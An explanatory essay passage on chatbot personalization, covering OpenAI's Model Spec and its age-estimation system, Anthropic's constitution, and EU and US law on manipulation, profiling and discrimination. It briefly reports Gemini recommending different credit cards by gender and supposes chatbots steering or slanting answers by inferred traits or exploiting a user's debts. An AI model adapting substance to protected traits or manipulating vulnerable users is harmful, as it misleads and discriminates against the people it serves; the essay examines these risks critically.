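OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives each rule a level of authority. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) wrote that personalization "should never override any principles above the 'guideline' level". Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and a model can depart from them because of the context, including "user history". Defaults one level up change only if a user or developer explicitly asks. Users can't override the levels reserved for OpenAI's own rules.

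OpenAI's rules therefore combine three of the four positions. A model may adapt freely where only a guideline applies, needs an explicit request to change the stronger defaults, and must follow the highest rules whoever is asking. But these levels don't correspond to the difference between style and substance. How much a user's history may affect an answer's framing depends on which level OpenAI has assigned to the relevant rule.

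The limit on personalization applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products, including ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages companies that build chatbots on its models to follow it but doesn't require them to. In the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI also acknowledged that its models didn't yet fully follow the document. In March 2026, it published a set of tests that *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as measuring how well models follow the Model Spec. A high score on individual answers wouldn't by itself show that different users get consistent answers.

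OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing the limit on personalization are unchanged.

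In a passage of the revised document that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also warns against taking inference too far. It writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out something a user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has made.

None of this discloses each use of personal information. OpenAI instead gives general notice. In the 2025 edition, it said that it provides transparency "primarily through this Model Spec" and committed to saying more when it adapts its models' behaviour in significant ways. The advice to use context silently or naturally suggests not telling users about each adaptation, although ChatGPT's "Sources" feature reveals some of the information behind an answer.

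Anthropic's equivalent document is *Claude’s Constitution*, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic wanted Claude to adapt its tone and style to the setting but keep the same underlying values and personality, which it compared to an actor playing different parts. It also wrote that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Like OpenAI, Anthropic warns that its model's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

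This rule also doesn't cover framing, because an actor can keep the same values while saying very different things. Claude could sincerely try to be fair to everyone and still emphasize different considerations to a tenant and a landlord.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec makes an explicit exception to treating everyone alike by allowing some rules to vary with user characteristics such as age. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes them as a way to provide "a safe, age-appropriate experience".

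In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating whether ChatGPT users were under 18 from signals such as how long an account had existed and when its owner was active, as well as relying on the age they stated. Users it estimated to be under 18 got extra protections, which adults could have removed by verifying their age. This is adaptation to an inferred trait, and it affects what ChatGPT will discuss as well as how it talks. It is also unusual because users can challenge the inference. A rule that let chatbots adapt only to traits users state would prohibit this system, and a fourteen-year-old could then avoid the protections by claiming to be an adult.

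Users have less control over how chatbots adapt to other traits. ChatGPT users can turn memory off or correct ChatGPT's summary of them, but neither stops the model from inferring things about them from the current chat. No general setting lets users allow a chatbot to use their occupation but not their gender, or to change its vocabulary but not its emphasis. Users can ask for these limits in their custom instructions, but they can't easily check whether the chatbot follows them.

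### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the systems impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic circumstances. A chatbot that used a person's debts to push them into a ruinous loan could fall under these bans. A slight political slant probably wouldn't, because it would be hard to show that it had changed a particular decision or caused significant harm.

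The Act's transparency rules don't require providers to say that a system has adapted to the user. Article 50 requires them to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. People must also be told when a system is recognising their emotions, but the Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or voice, so the rule doesn't cover inferring someone's mood from what they type.

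Data-protection law applies more directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, interests or behaviour. A chatbot that builds up a picture of its user from old conversations fits that definition. The company must have a legal basis for this, explain its purposes, and give users access to their data on request. Data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin or political opinions get extra protection, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this can include data that reveal such traits only indirectly.

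Article 22, the regulation's strongest limit on automated decisions, is much narrower. It applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. Choosing simpler words or putting one argument first would rarely qualify. Access rights are easier to apply to a stored profile than to an estimate that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply.

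In the United States, laws against discrimination matter most when a chatbot gives advice about credit or housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. Wang and colleagues raise possible legal concerns about Gemini, which suggested different credit cards to men and women. Google isn't the lender, but for some purposes the Act's regulations also treat a business as a creditor if it regularly refers applicants to lenders. One question is whether recommending a card in a chat counts as a referral.

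A similar question arises under the Fair Housing Act, which prohibits statements about the sale or rental of a home that indicate a preference based on race, sex or other protected traits. The Act also covers steering, in which an estate agent directs people to different neighbourhoods because of such a trait. A chatbot that did the same would affect users in much the same way. But legislators wrote the Act for people and businesses in the housing market, and it is unclear how far it applies to general advice from a chatbot.

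The Future of Privacy Forum expects personalized chatbots to test consumer protection, product liability and data protection law as well. Newer state laws specifically address chatbots but hardly limit how they adapt. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, defines them partly by whether they retain information about users "to personalize the interaction". It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, has similar requirements and adds protections for minors.

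None of these laws generally requires a chatbot to use the same tone or framing with everyone, or to tell users when it doesn't. A company would probably not break any of them if its chatbot gave the sixteen-year-old and the property manager opposite verdicts on rent control.
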